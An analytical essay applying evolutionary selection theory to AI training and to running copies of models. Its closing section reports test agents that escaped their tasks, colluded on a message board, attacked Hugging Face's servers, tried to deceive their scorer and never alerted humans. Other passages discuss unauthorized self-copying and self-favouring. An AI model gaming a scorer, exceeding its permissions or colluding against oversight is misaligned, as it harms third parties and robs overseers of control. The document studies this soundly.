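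Training can't reward an answer that the model has no chance of producing, so that answer can't spread. Even if 1% of answers are right, only about 4% of groups of four contain a right one. The assumption that better variants are available fails here too. In Rad and colleagues' model, if there are several ways to be right, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over.

Developers can vary the answers in a group by using different models as well as chance, as *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) proposes. The answers would then not all come from clones, although GRPO would still train a single model.

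Even if kinds of answer are what evolves, a GRPO group is a poor candidate for group adaptation. Suppose one group scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 and another scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first has three times as many right answers, but after normalization the advantages in each group add up to zero. If we treat advantage as fitness, every group has the same average fitness, so Price's between-group term is zero. All the selection is then within groups, whereas in a population of aphid clones it is all between groups.

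### Choosing among checkpoints

During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at a particular moment. They may test several and then release one or train it further. Choosing a checkpoint is more like selection than gradient training is, because developers, like the poultry breeder, pick from candidates that differ, and anything built on the chosen checkpoint inherits its weights.

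Model choice still fits Grafen's assumptions badly. A developer might have five checkpoints to choose from, but if they come from one training run, they are more like one animal at five ages than five siblings. The developer also can't select a better set of weights if it isn't among the five.

Developers also have foresight. They can reject the checkpoint with the best score because it would cost too much to run, or keep a weaker one because they expect it to respond better to more training. Natural selection can't favor a design that does worse now because it will lead to a better one later. Foresight may get a series of models out of a local optimum, so it can produce better designs than selection would. But with foresight, the success of the current candidates is no longer the only systematic cause of change, so we can't use the links to predict where the series will end up.

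The developer's criteria can also change. Suppose checkpoint A solves 80% of a set of coding problems and follows the developer's safety rules 90% of the time, while B solves 70% and follows the rules 99% of the time. A developer who cares most about coding will choose A, but the same developer may choose B after an accident. If the criteria change between choices, the series of models has no fixed objective function to maximize.

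A model's commercial success also depends on its rivals. If the best competing model solves 75% of the coding problems, A may attract many customers, but if it solves 85%, A may attract few. Grafen's proof excludes this kind of dependence, as it does for the insects that do better on the less crowded plant.

Automated systems can breed programs on a larger scale. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents (programs that use a language model to write software). It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on standard coding problems. It therefore has variation, inheritance and many generations. But the philosopher Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that human designers chose the tests, so they still decide which agents have descendants.

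### Reproduction, reward or the developer's criterion

Two maximands can both pass link V only if they differ by a constant, so it matters which one we choose for an AI model. Suppose a developer has three checkpoints and releases the one with the best test score:

| Checkpoint | Reward in training | Developer's test score | Copies in use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 0.85 | 80 | 100,000 |
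| C | 0.80 | 75 | 0 |

Model A earns the most reward, but model B has the highest test score and the most copies in use. Only reward affects reinforcement learning. The developer then chooses a model by its test score. The number of copies follows from that choice and need not affect the next model, since a successor built from B inherits the same weights whether B ran as ten copies or a hundred thousand. Copies in use are therefore a poor measure of reproductive success unless they lead to further models. This comparison doesn't show whether a model develops the goal of increasing any of these measures.

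Training also rewards only what the scorer measures. Rad and colleagues subtract the share of wrong answers a checker accepts from the share of right answers it accepts. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.7, and in their model training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect checker, but takes longer. If the checker accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the difference is negative and wrong answers take over. When they trained a small language model to write Python code with artificial errors in the scoring, its accuracy rose if the difference was positive and fell if it was negative, as their model predicted.

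Lo and Zhao (2026) make the conflict between reproduction and an evaluator's criterion explicit in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each member of a lineage takes one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability p, the second succeeds whenever the first fails, and members that take the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if a fraction p of its members take the first action, because a lineage whose members always take the same action eventually dies out.

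Suppose p is 0.7, but an evaluator rewards lineages for having only 0.4 of their members take the first action. A lineage at 0.4 loses 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18 in expected log growth, which is about 17% less growth per generation. If the agents generate variants of themselves and keep those that the evaluator scores highest, they approach 0.4 while their measured performance improves. Generating more variants gets them there faster. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection on actual growth can eventually correct the population's behaviour, but perhaps slowly.

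Selection also spreads a good behaviour slowly when it starts out rare. Lo and Zhao compare this with "Lamarckian" evolution, in which individuals pass on what they learn, so adaptation doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. Gradient training is closer to Lamarckian evolution than to Darwinian selection, because each step builds on the improvements from the last.

### Does natural selection already act on AI?

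Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. He concluded that the most successful AI agents would tend to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't by itself favour selfishness. The outcome depends on what is selected and on who controls reproduction, and at present companies, regulators and customers mostly favour AIs that are helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals. But they agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

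Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction in the abstract of their 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", reprinted by The Living Library. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI is getting close to the ecosystem kind, but don't claim it is there yet. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits and improve by design, so it might evolve much faster than organisms do.

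Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect how easily people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is weak evidence about general AI agents, since a chess program can only choose moves.

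The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people copy and modify AI models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks like ecology. Boudry compares these people to the many farmers and dog owners who bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He accepts that some people will select AIs for attacks or addictiveness, but says those traits would still serve the purposes of the people who selected them.

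A simulated market may pose a problem for that last argument. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given before each task. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for each token they produced. The simulation replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. The model wrote the new agents' prompts by varying those of the most profitable survivors. In a third, neutral condition, the simulation chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy.

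| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Average earnings per round, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | −215 to +70 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | −209 to −60 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | – |

The earnings follow from the payment rules. Selection had improved the population in the token market, but the average agent was still losing money after 25 rounds. The changes in the neutral condition weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting a prompt may by itself make agents more thorough. Compared with that condition, selection significantly raised accuracy in the first market and lowered accuracy and token use in the second.

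Nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed because agents that used fewer tokens also tended to be less accurate (the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents), much as the deer's legs lengthened when selection favoured speed. The agents never learned the payment rule and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned the collapse. People set the prices, as Boudry would stress, but nobody selected for inaccuracy. The case for natural selection is clearer here than in gradient training, because the agents' prompts varied, their descendants inherited the prompts, and some agents left more descendants than others. But the model's weights never changed, and the researchers built the whole copying system.

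Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even when humans control it, because developers can test only a complex AI system's behavior, and tests may miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this carries some risk, but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years knowing nothing about genetics. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

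That would change if AI systems copied themselves. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which language models exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies of themselves. They don't think evolution produced this behavior, but it could allow evolution outside human control to begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. If self-copying programs varied, passed on their differences and competed for computers, the number of surviving copies would be a plausible maximand, whereas it isn't for a model that a developer trains and selects.

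## Many running copies of one AI model

A developer can run the same weights thousands of times at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own input and task, and normally stops when the task is finished. All six links hold for clonal groups, such as aphid clones. Instances of one model also start out identical, but unlike aphids they have no offspring.

### Weights as a shared genotype

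The obvious way to apply the theory is to treat the weights as the genotype, each instance as a member, and all the instances of a model as the group. The group's phenotype is everything the instances do. All the instances have the same p-score, as do the answers in a GRPO group, so there is no selection within the group. The instances are closer to a pure clone than any aphid colony, because aphid colonies pick up mutations and intruders.

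Gardner and Grafen's theorem also requires a population of groups that reproduce. If there is only one model, there is only one group, with no others to differ from. Links I, II and III then hold trivially, because no gene frequency can change and no variant can spread. Link V holds because its condition, that agents differ, is not met. Link IV fails because even a better set of weights would not spread, and link VI fails with it.

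Rival models could provide the missing population. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 running instances, and a month later customers are running 1,200 of A and 800 of B. A's share of instances has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, as Price's equation predicts if we count running instances as offspring. But the share might have risen because A's developer cut its price, and the theorem assumes that a group's success depends only on its own phenotype.

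Most instances also work in separate conversations and don't affect one another. Like the aphids that feed alone, they could pass the test for group adaptation without being organized. The more interesting groups are teams, in which several instances divide a job.

### The stored checkpoint as a queen

An insect colony with one reproducing queen is a closer parallel, because instances don't copy themselves. A computer loads each one from a stored checkpoint, and developers usually start from that checkpoint when they make a successor. In the terms of the 2026 colony model, the checkpoint has a reproductive value of 1 and the instances have a value of 0.

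Every instance has the same weights as the checkpoint, which is the colony's "queen", so its relatedness to the queen is 1, and it doesn't matter whether we say the queen or the workers control the colony. Twyman and Gardner note that Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) described real workers as having no agency and as having properties controlled entirely by the queen's genes. That description fits instances of an AI model better than it fits ants.

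Even with perfect relatedness, however, there is no response to selection without rivals. In the colony model, that response is proportional to the variance of the queens' p-scores, which is zero when there is only one checkpoint.

The parallel also fails because an instance's work doesn't directly reproduce the model. Ant workers turn food into young queens, so a colony that forages better leaves more daughter colonies. An instance that does its job well produces an answer and leaves the checkpoint unchanged, and its good work leads to more copies or to a successor only if people decide that it should.

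An instance can influence later weights only if a developer trains a new model on its conversations. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) includes a story, written by a language model, about an assistant that fills its conversations with kindness in the hope that some future AI will learn from the archive. An instance whose conversations a developer kept would be a little like a worker insect that managed to lay an egg, except that it would pass on text instead of genes. All the instances have the same weights, so choosing among their conversations isn't selection among different weights.

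### What makes the copies differ

Both the 2009 and the 2026 models assume that a group's genotype fully determines its phenotype. This is false for instances of an AI model, because their behaviour also depends on their input. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, for example, agents with identical weights ended up far more accurate in one market than in the other because their system prompts had diverged.

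| Source of difference | What it changes | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | the answer | yes |
| System prompt or user's request | what the instance reads | yes |
| Memory of earlier work | what the instance reads | yes |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose) | the weights | no |

Random choice doesn't undermine the theorem, which averages over chance. Prompts are harder to fit into it. If we treat a prompt as part of the environment, like the leaf an aphid feeds on, the instances are clones, but their genotype doesn't determine what they do. If we count the prompt as part of the genotype, which seems right when a new agent inherits its parent's prompt, the genotype comes much closer to determining behaviour, but instances with different prompts are no longer clones. Neither option satisfies both assumptions unless every instance has the same prompt.

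Okasha and Paternotte's distinction between actual and possible p-scores matters when instances of a model run with different prompts. If nobody passes the prompts on, differences between them can't produce a lasting change. Once a developer starts copying the prompts of successful instances, selection can act within a group that had looked uniform.

Users can also give copies opposing goals. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, two instances with identical weights have instructions to push the price in opposite directions.

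Instances of a model that keep private notes will gradually come to know different things. The 2025 essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that instances that share notes can have a common plan, so we might sometimes regard them as a single AI. Once training has ended, the notes may be the main place where the AI's knowledge and plans can change.

Instances with identical weights can also differ greatly in how much of their internal processing they share. As a model reads a text, it computes activations, which are intermediate numbers that later steps use. Suppose a model is asked to write some code and then, in the same conversation, to check it for security flaws. The model can use activations from the first request during both tasks, so a hidden signal to leave a flaw in place could affect both. If, before the check, the developer inserts a new instruction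 at the very start of the text, the model has to recompute those activations.

Fine-tuning violates the clonal condition. Two models fine-tuned from the same original are more like close relatives than clones, but counting the weights they share doesn't measure their relatedness, which depends on how they compare with the rest of a population. The essay suggests that a common training history could still make it easier for them to cooperate, since they may have similar goals and represent the world in similar ways.

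### Goals that contain the word "my"

Even exact copies can have opposed interests. Suppose two instances each have the goal "my task should succeed", and they have to divide a limited amount of computing time:

| Division of computing time | Chance that A's task succeeds | Chance that B's task succeeds | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half each | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
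| All to B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A and B have identically worded goals, but "my" refers to A's task in A's goal and B's task in B's, so A wants the first division and B wants the third. If their goal were instead "as many tasks as possible should succeed", both would want the first, even though B's task would then certainly fail.

Aphid clones avoid this problem because a gene's success under natural selection depends on how many copies of it exist, regardless of which bodies they are in. Selection can therefore shape an aphid to act as though her clone-mates' offspring were her own. Identical weights alone don't make instances of an AI model act this way. Whether an instance acts for its own task or for the whole group's depends on what its training rewarded and on the instructions in its prompt.

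Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a reason why an agent with self-referring goals might want its copies not to have such goals. Suppose someone who cares only about her own future selves is about to be copied. She cares equally about both copies, so she would want each to care about the other as much as itself. In the example above, she would want all the computing time to go to A. After the copying, B would prefer to keep its time, so she has a reason to change her own values in advance. This works for an agent that can foresee the copying and alter its own values, but not for two existing copies that already care only about their own tasks.

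### Rewards for each instance and rewards for the team

A developer can train copies to compete or to cooperate by choosing which copies are rewarded for which results. *Different senses* describes one model playing a game as three players, red, blue and green. If each colour's moves are trained only on that colour's reward, training doesn't directly reward red moves for helping green, even though the same weights choose the moves for both. A developer could instead give two instances separate parts of a maths problem and reward both only if the combined solution is right. Even two different models could share a reward if they took turns and the developer scored them as one player during training.

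In the effort model for partial relatives, with both constants set to 2, a group of clones evolves the group optimum, an effort of 1, which gives each member a payoff of 2.

Now suppose the members are four instances in training, and training credits each instance's payoff only to that instance's own choices. An extra unit of effort still adds 2 to the group's total, but the instance making the effort gets only a quarter of that, or 0.5. Training therefore raises effort only to 0.25, and the payoff settles at about 1.44. Four unrelated animals would evolve the same effort. If training instead rewards every instance for the team's total, effort rises to 1.

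This calculation uses an idealized form of training, but it shows that training can reward copies of a model for cheating each other even though their weights are identical. Among aphid clones, by contrast, identical genes remove selection for cheating. A shared reward equalizes the copies' payoffs whatever their weights are, much as giving all the hens in a productive cage a chance to breed equalizes the hens' payoffs whatever their genes are.

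If two instances share a reward and fail together, the reward doesn't show which of them made the mistake, so both learn more slowly than they would from separate rewards. Developers may therefore prefer individual rewards even when they want the instances to work together.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's argument concerns whole brain emulations, programs that would imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work. Nobody has built one. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. This definition depends on motives, unlike Gardner and Grafen's, under which a group of aphids with no motives can qualify.

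Shulman argues that a superorganism of emulations would be extremely productive. A worker's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The owner of an emulation could save it at its most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of less than about an hour. The owner could also try different ways of teaching thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would not resist this treatment, as emulations that cared about their own survival would.

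The owner could also keep the copies loyal by deleting them often. Every new copy would start with the same motives as the saved version, so the owner could test that version exhaustively and then replace each copy before experience changed its motives.

Shulman expects competition to favour these groups. If copying is cheap, the number of emulations grows until wages barely pay for the computers they run on. A lineage with even a modest advantage can then outbid the others for hardware. His most extreme example is a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. A superorganism could still attack where individuals who feared death would hold back, because it could replace its dead with new copies.

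It isn't obvious that any mind would accept deletion so readily. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. He admits that the question was about a person's successor, not copies that exist alongside her. He adds that a copy might instead accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier might accept death.

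An abstract for a seminar he gave that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent software in general. Today's language models already fit part of the argument, because developers start instances from a saved state and discard them after use without needing their consent. But Shulman's forecast depends on lineages that compete for hardware and multiply when they win, and a single model has no such population of rival groups.

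### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that shared values would achieve so much. Identical values don't guarantee good coordination, and minds with different values can coordinate through property, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that it will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. An owner could then get most of the productivity gains Shulman describes without special loyalty between copies.

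Hanson also thinks that sharing values has drawbacks, which grow with the size of the group. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. If an owner keeps only one version, it will do reasonably well on average, but a specialist will do each job better. Hanson observes that evolution and human organizations have produced much more loyalty within small teams than within nations or species.

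He does accept that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values, and so could coordinate "a bit better". He disagrees with Shulman mostly about scale.

The objection about specialists is weaker for language models, because much of what an instance learns on the job is in its notes, which a developer can copy into another instance without merging any weights. The objection is stronger for models that developers have fine-tuned for different jobs. Hanson's point about coordination applies in both cases, since two instances with the same aim can still duplicate each other's work or act on conflicting information.

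### Which individual is acting?

Shulman and Hanson assume that we can count the individuals. Kulveit's essay questions this assumption and takes its title from Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. We can count each trunk as an individual, because felling one leaves the others standing, or count the whole grove as one.

In an AI system, more things could count as the individual. It might be a single conversation, the weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and manner through updates. It might also be a character. Kulveit suggests that the weights that produce a helpful assistant called Claude could also produce a sneaky one called Fraud, and with enough examples a developer could probably train a different model to play Claude. The individual might even be a loose collective of all the AI systems that have learned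 from similar data.

Whether instances of a model form a clonal group depends on what counts as the individual. If the weights are the individual, the instances are parts of one individual, and there is no group to explain. If each instance is an individual, the instances form a clonal group. If the character is the individual, two instances of one model may be different individuals, and instances of two different models may be the same one. Kulveit recommends asking whether a conclusion about AI safety still holds when we change what counts as the individual. The claim that identical weights make a clonal group does not hold under all three choices.

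Kulveit thinks that human intuitions may lead us to expect an AI to have more stable goals than it does, and also to overlook cooperation between systems that never communicate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do.

Separate instances of a model don't share a brain, but they can predict one another. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Holding the other player's choice fixed, each does better by defecting. But under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If its copy is certain to make the same choice, the agent can expect 3 points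 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate.

The copies don't have to match perfectly. If q is the probability that the other instance makes the same choice, cooperating yields 3q points on average and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Different prompts and memories could push q below that threshold. Even above it, each copy is maximizing only its own points, so this kind of cooperation doesn't require a common goal. Kulveit supports these possibilities with analogies and stories, and offers no measurements of how often real models reason this way.

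### Games between copies

Two recent experiments provide evidence on whether copies cooperate. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players. In a two-player game, each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points while the pair gained 0.6.

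In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told the models to favour the collective, to favour themselves, or neither. Each combination ran for 100 games. The table gives the change in a model's average contribution when it believed it was playing itself, for pairs with matching instructions:

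| Model | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, selfish models gave two or three points more to a supposed copy, as we would expect if they reasoned that a copy would do as they did. But all four collective-minded models gave less to a supposed copy, which this reasoning doesn't explain. The researchers suspect that models became wary of an opponent with abilities like their own.

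The second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models each round who their partner was, and no longer asked for their reasoning. Long and Teplica regard the results as similar but somewhat weaker. The change looks larger for these matched pairs, because the big increases among selfish models almost disappeared and two of the four became decreases. The original effect may therefore have depended heavily on the wording and the reminders.

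The third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game and 50 games for each condition. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. When Sonnet 4 instances were told that they were playing themselves, those with collective instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more, while those with selfish instructions showed no significant change. Given the same information, Qwen3 instances with selfish instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more, and Llama 4 instances with selfish instructions contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant effect.

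None of these studies compares groups of copies with groups of different models. The first two always paired different models and the third always grouped identical ones, so only the label varied within each study. We can't compare the studies with each other either, because the groups differed in size.

In one part of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 16 models each played a copy of themselves and every other model in 38 games, five times per pairing. The prompts mentioned only "another player", so a model had no direct way of knowing that it faced a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative models cooperated less than usual when their partner tended to defect.

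Even if a model cooperated more with its copy than with other models, that wouldn't show that copies favour one another, because models differ greatly in how readily they cooperate with anyone. Across the 25 models in the study, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Many models also respond to what their partner does. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its partner cooperated, but only 0.3% after its partner defected. Two copies of it can keep cooperating, whereas cooperation with GPT-5 Nano would soon end, so copies can do better together simply because both are cooperative.

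GPT-5 Nano is the clearest evidence that identical weights aren't enough to make copies of a model cooperate. It cooperated in less than 2.7% of cases in every round. Two copies of it have a relatedness of 1 by the genetic measure, yet they would nearly always defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

Cooperation also depended on how many rounds were left. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation an end in itself for Opus, but can't rule out that the model didn't reason backwards from the last round.

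A better test would pair each model with a copy of itself and with a different model that cooperates equally often. It would also separately vary what each model believes about its partner. This would distinguish recognition of a copy from a general willingness to cooperate.

Models may also favour their copies when they judge written work. Long and Teplica cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which language models gave biased scores to their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could tell their own text from that of other models and people. After fine-tuning, models that recognized their own text better also preferred it more strongly. This study does compare a model's own output with that of others, but a model might just favour the style it would have used. Davidson and colleagues, also in 2024, found no consistent self-recognition when models had to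 pick their own answer from a set. The models seemed to choose the answer they judged best.

There is less evidence on whether models would protect one another. When Kulveit asked Claude Opus what it might do if a militaristic, nationalist AI were about to replace it, its suggestions included working with other AI systems or instances that shared its ethical commitments. It said it doubted it could carry these suggestions out. The question was hypothetical, and Claude based the proposed alliance on shared values, which other models could also have.

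The players in Long and Teplica's games never talked to each other and had no job to divide up. OpenAI's agents had far more contact with each other when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

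## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and had not meant them to communicate. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization.

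The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

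OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the researchers. It could also redact non-public information. The researchers couldn't run experiments on the main model. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the agents they used may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attackers were.

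### How the agents found one another

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let some run for days.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

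The board brought together 1,200 agents that already had the same problem, rather than a random sample. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

The agents did not all have the same weights. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attackers to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the 95% may not have been exact clones, because OpenAI later locked away several checkpoints from the internal model's family. If we treat the Sol agents as intruders in a clone, their share falls between the average shares of intruders in the British and Italian aphid galls. But aphid intruders mostly avoided defending the gall, whereas some Sol agents helped with the attack. Agents often named themselves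 after their tasks, so their names gave little indication of which model they ran on.

### How they divided the work

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, it gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The researchers call this second agent PHASEONE[big]. It assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents, many of which passed on parts of their jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

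It never controlled the whole board. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack. Agents often specialized in one "lane" of the work and developed rules for shared resources. In one team, only agent B was supposed to update a certain file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. D replaced the file when nobody objected, and B later thanked it.

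At other times coordination failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten work it had asked to be left alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after the attack's eleven most important coordinators had stopped running. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine, so the drop doesn't show that the other agents depended on the coordinators.

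### Refusals and objections

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. We can't assume that all the others refused.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept investigating Hugging Face's systems but decided not to restart or delete any machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. An agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that vetoed the email was the one whose discoveries had set off the attack.

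Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent's justification for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". The researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of the following days looking for a way to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face came out of this effort and seemed aimed mainly at understanding the scorer, not at stealing answers.

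The researchers' AI analysts classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
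| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding them online. The accounts overlap because records of earlier attempts might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

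The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

### Three readings of the cooperation

The agents may have shared a collective goal, such as getting as many of them as possible past the scorer. Many helped others in ways that didn't benefit their own tasks, and the researchers noticed no agents trying to benefit from the board without contributing. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. In one kind of experiment, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, when it could no longer use the information itself.

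But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen the flag, because they thought the scorer would fail them for it. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out. They told one reluctant agent that it was poisoned, so it would lose nothing, and that its sacrifice could save hundreds. Like a sterile worker ant, which has no offspring to lose, a poisoned agent had to care only slightly about others for helping to be worthwhile. If the reluctant agent had cared about every agent's task as much as its own, the recruiters wouldn't have needed to tell it that it had nothing to lose.

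The agent that first proposed these experiments later cancelled its own experiment. It thought the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%. An agent trying to get as many of 1,000 other agents as possible to pass would accept a 20% risk to its own task if the experiment raised each agent's chances by more than 0.02 percentage points. The agent may have thought the information was worth less than that, but its reasoning gave a lot of weight to its own task.

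A second interpretation is that the agents pursued the same individual goal in parallel. Each was trying to pass its own task, and a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped them all. This explains why agents with impossible tasks dominated the board and why nearly all the attackers sought information about the scorer. It doesn't require a collective goal, because two copies that are each trying to make "my task" succeed don't have one. But it doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances of passing or passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

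The third reading is that agents imitated what they saw on the board. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that a technique worked, and agents that arrived later joined quickly. We would expect this from imitation, but also from agents that each received the same useful information.

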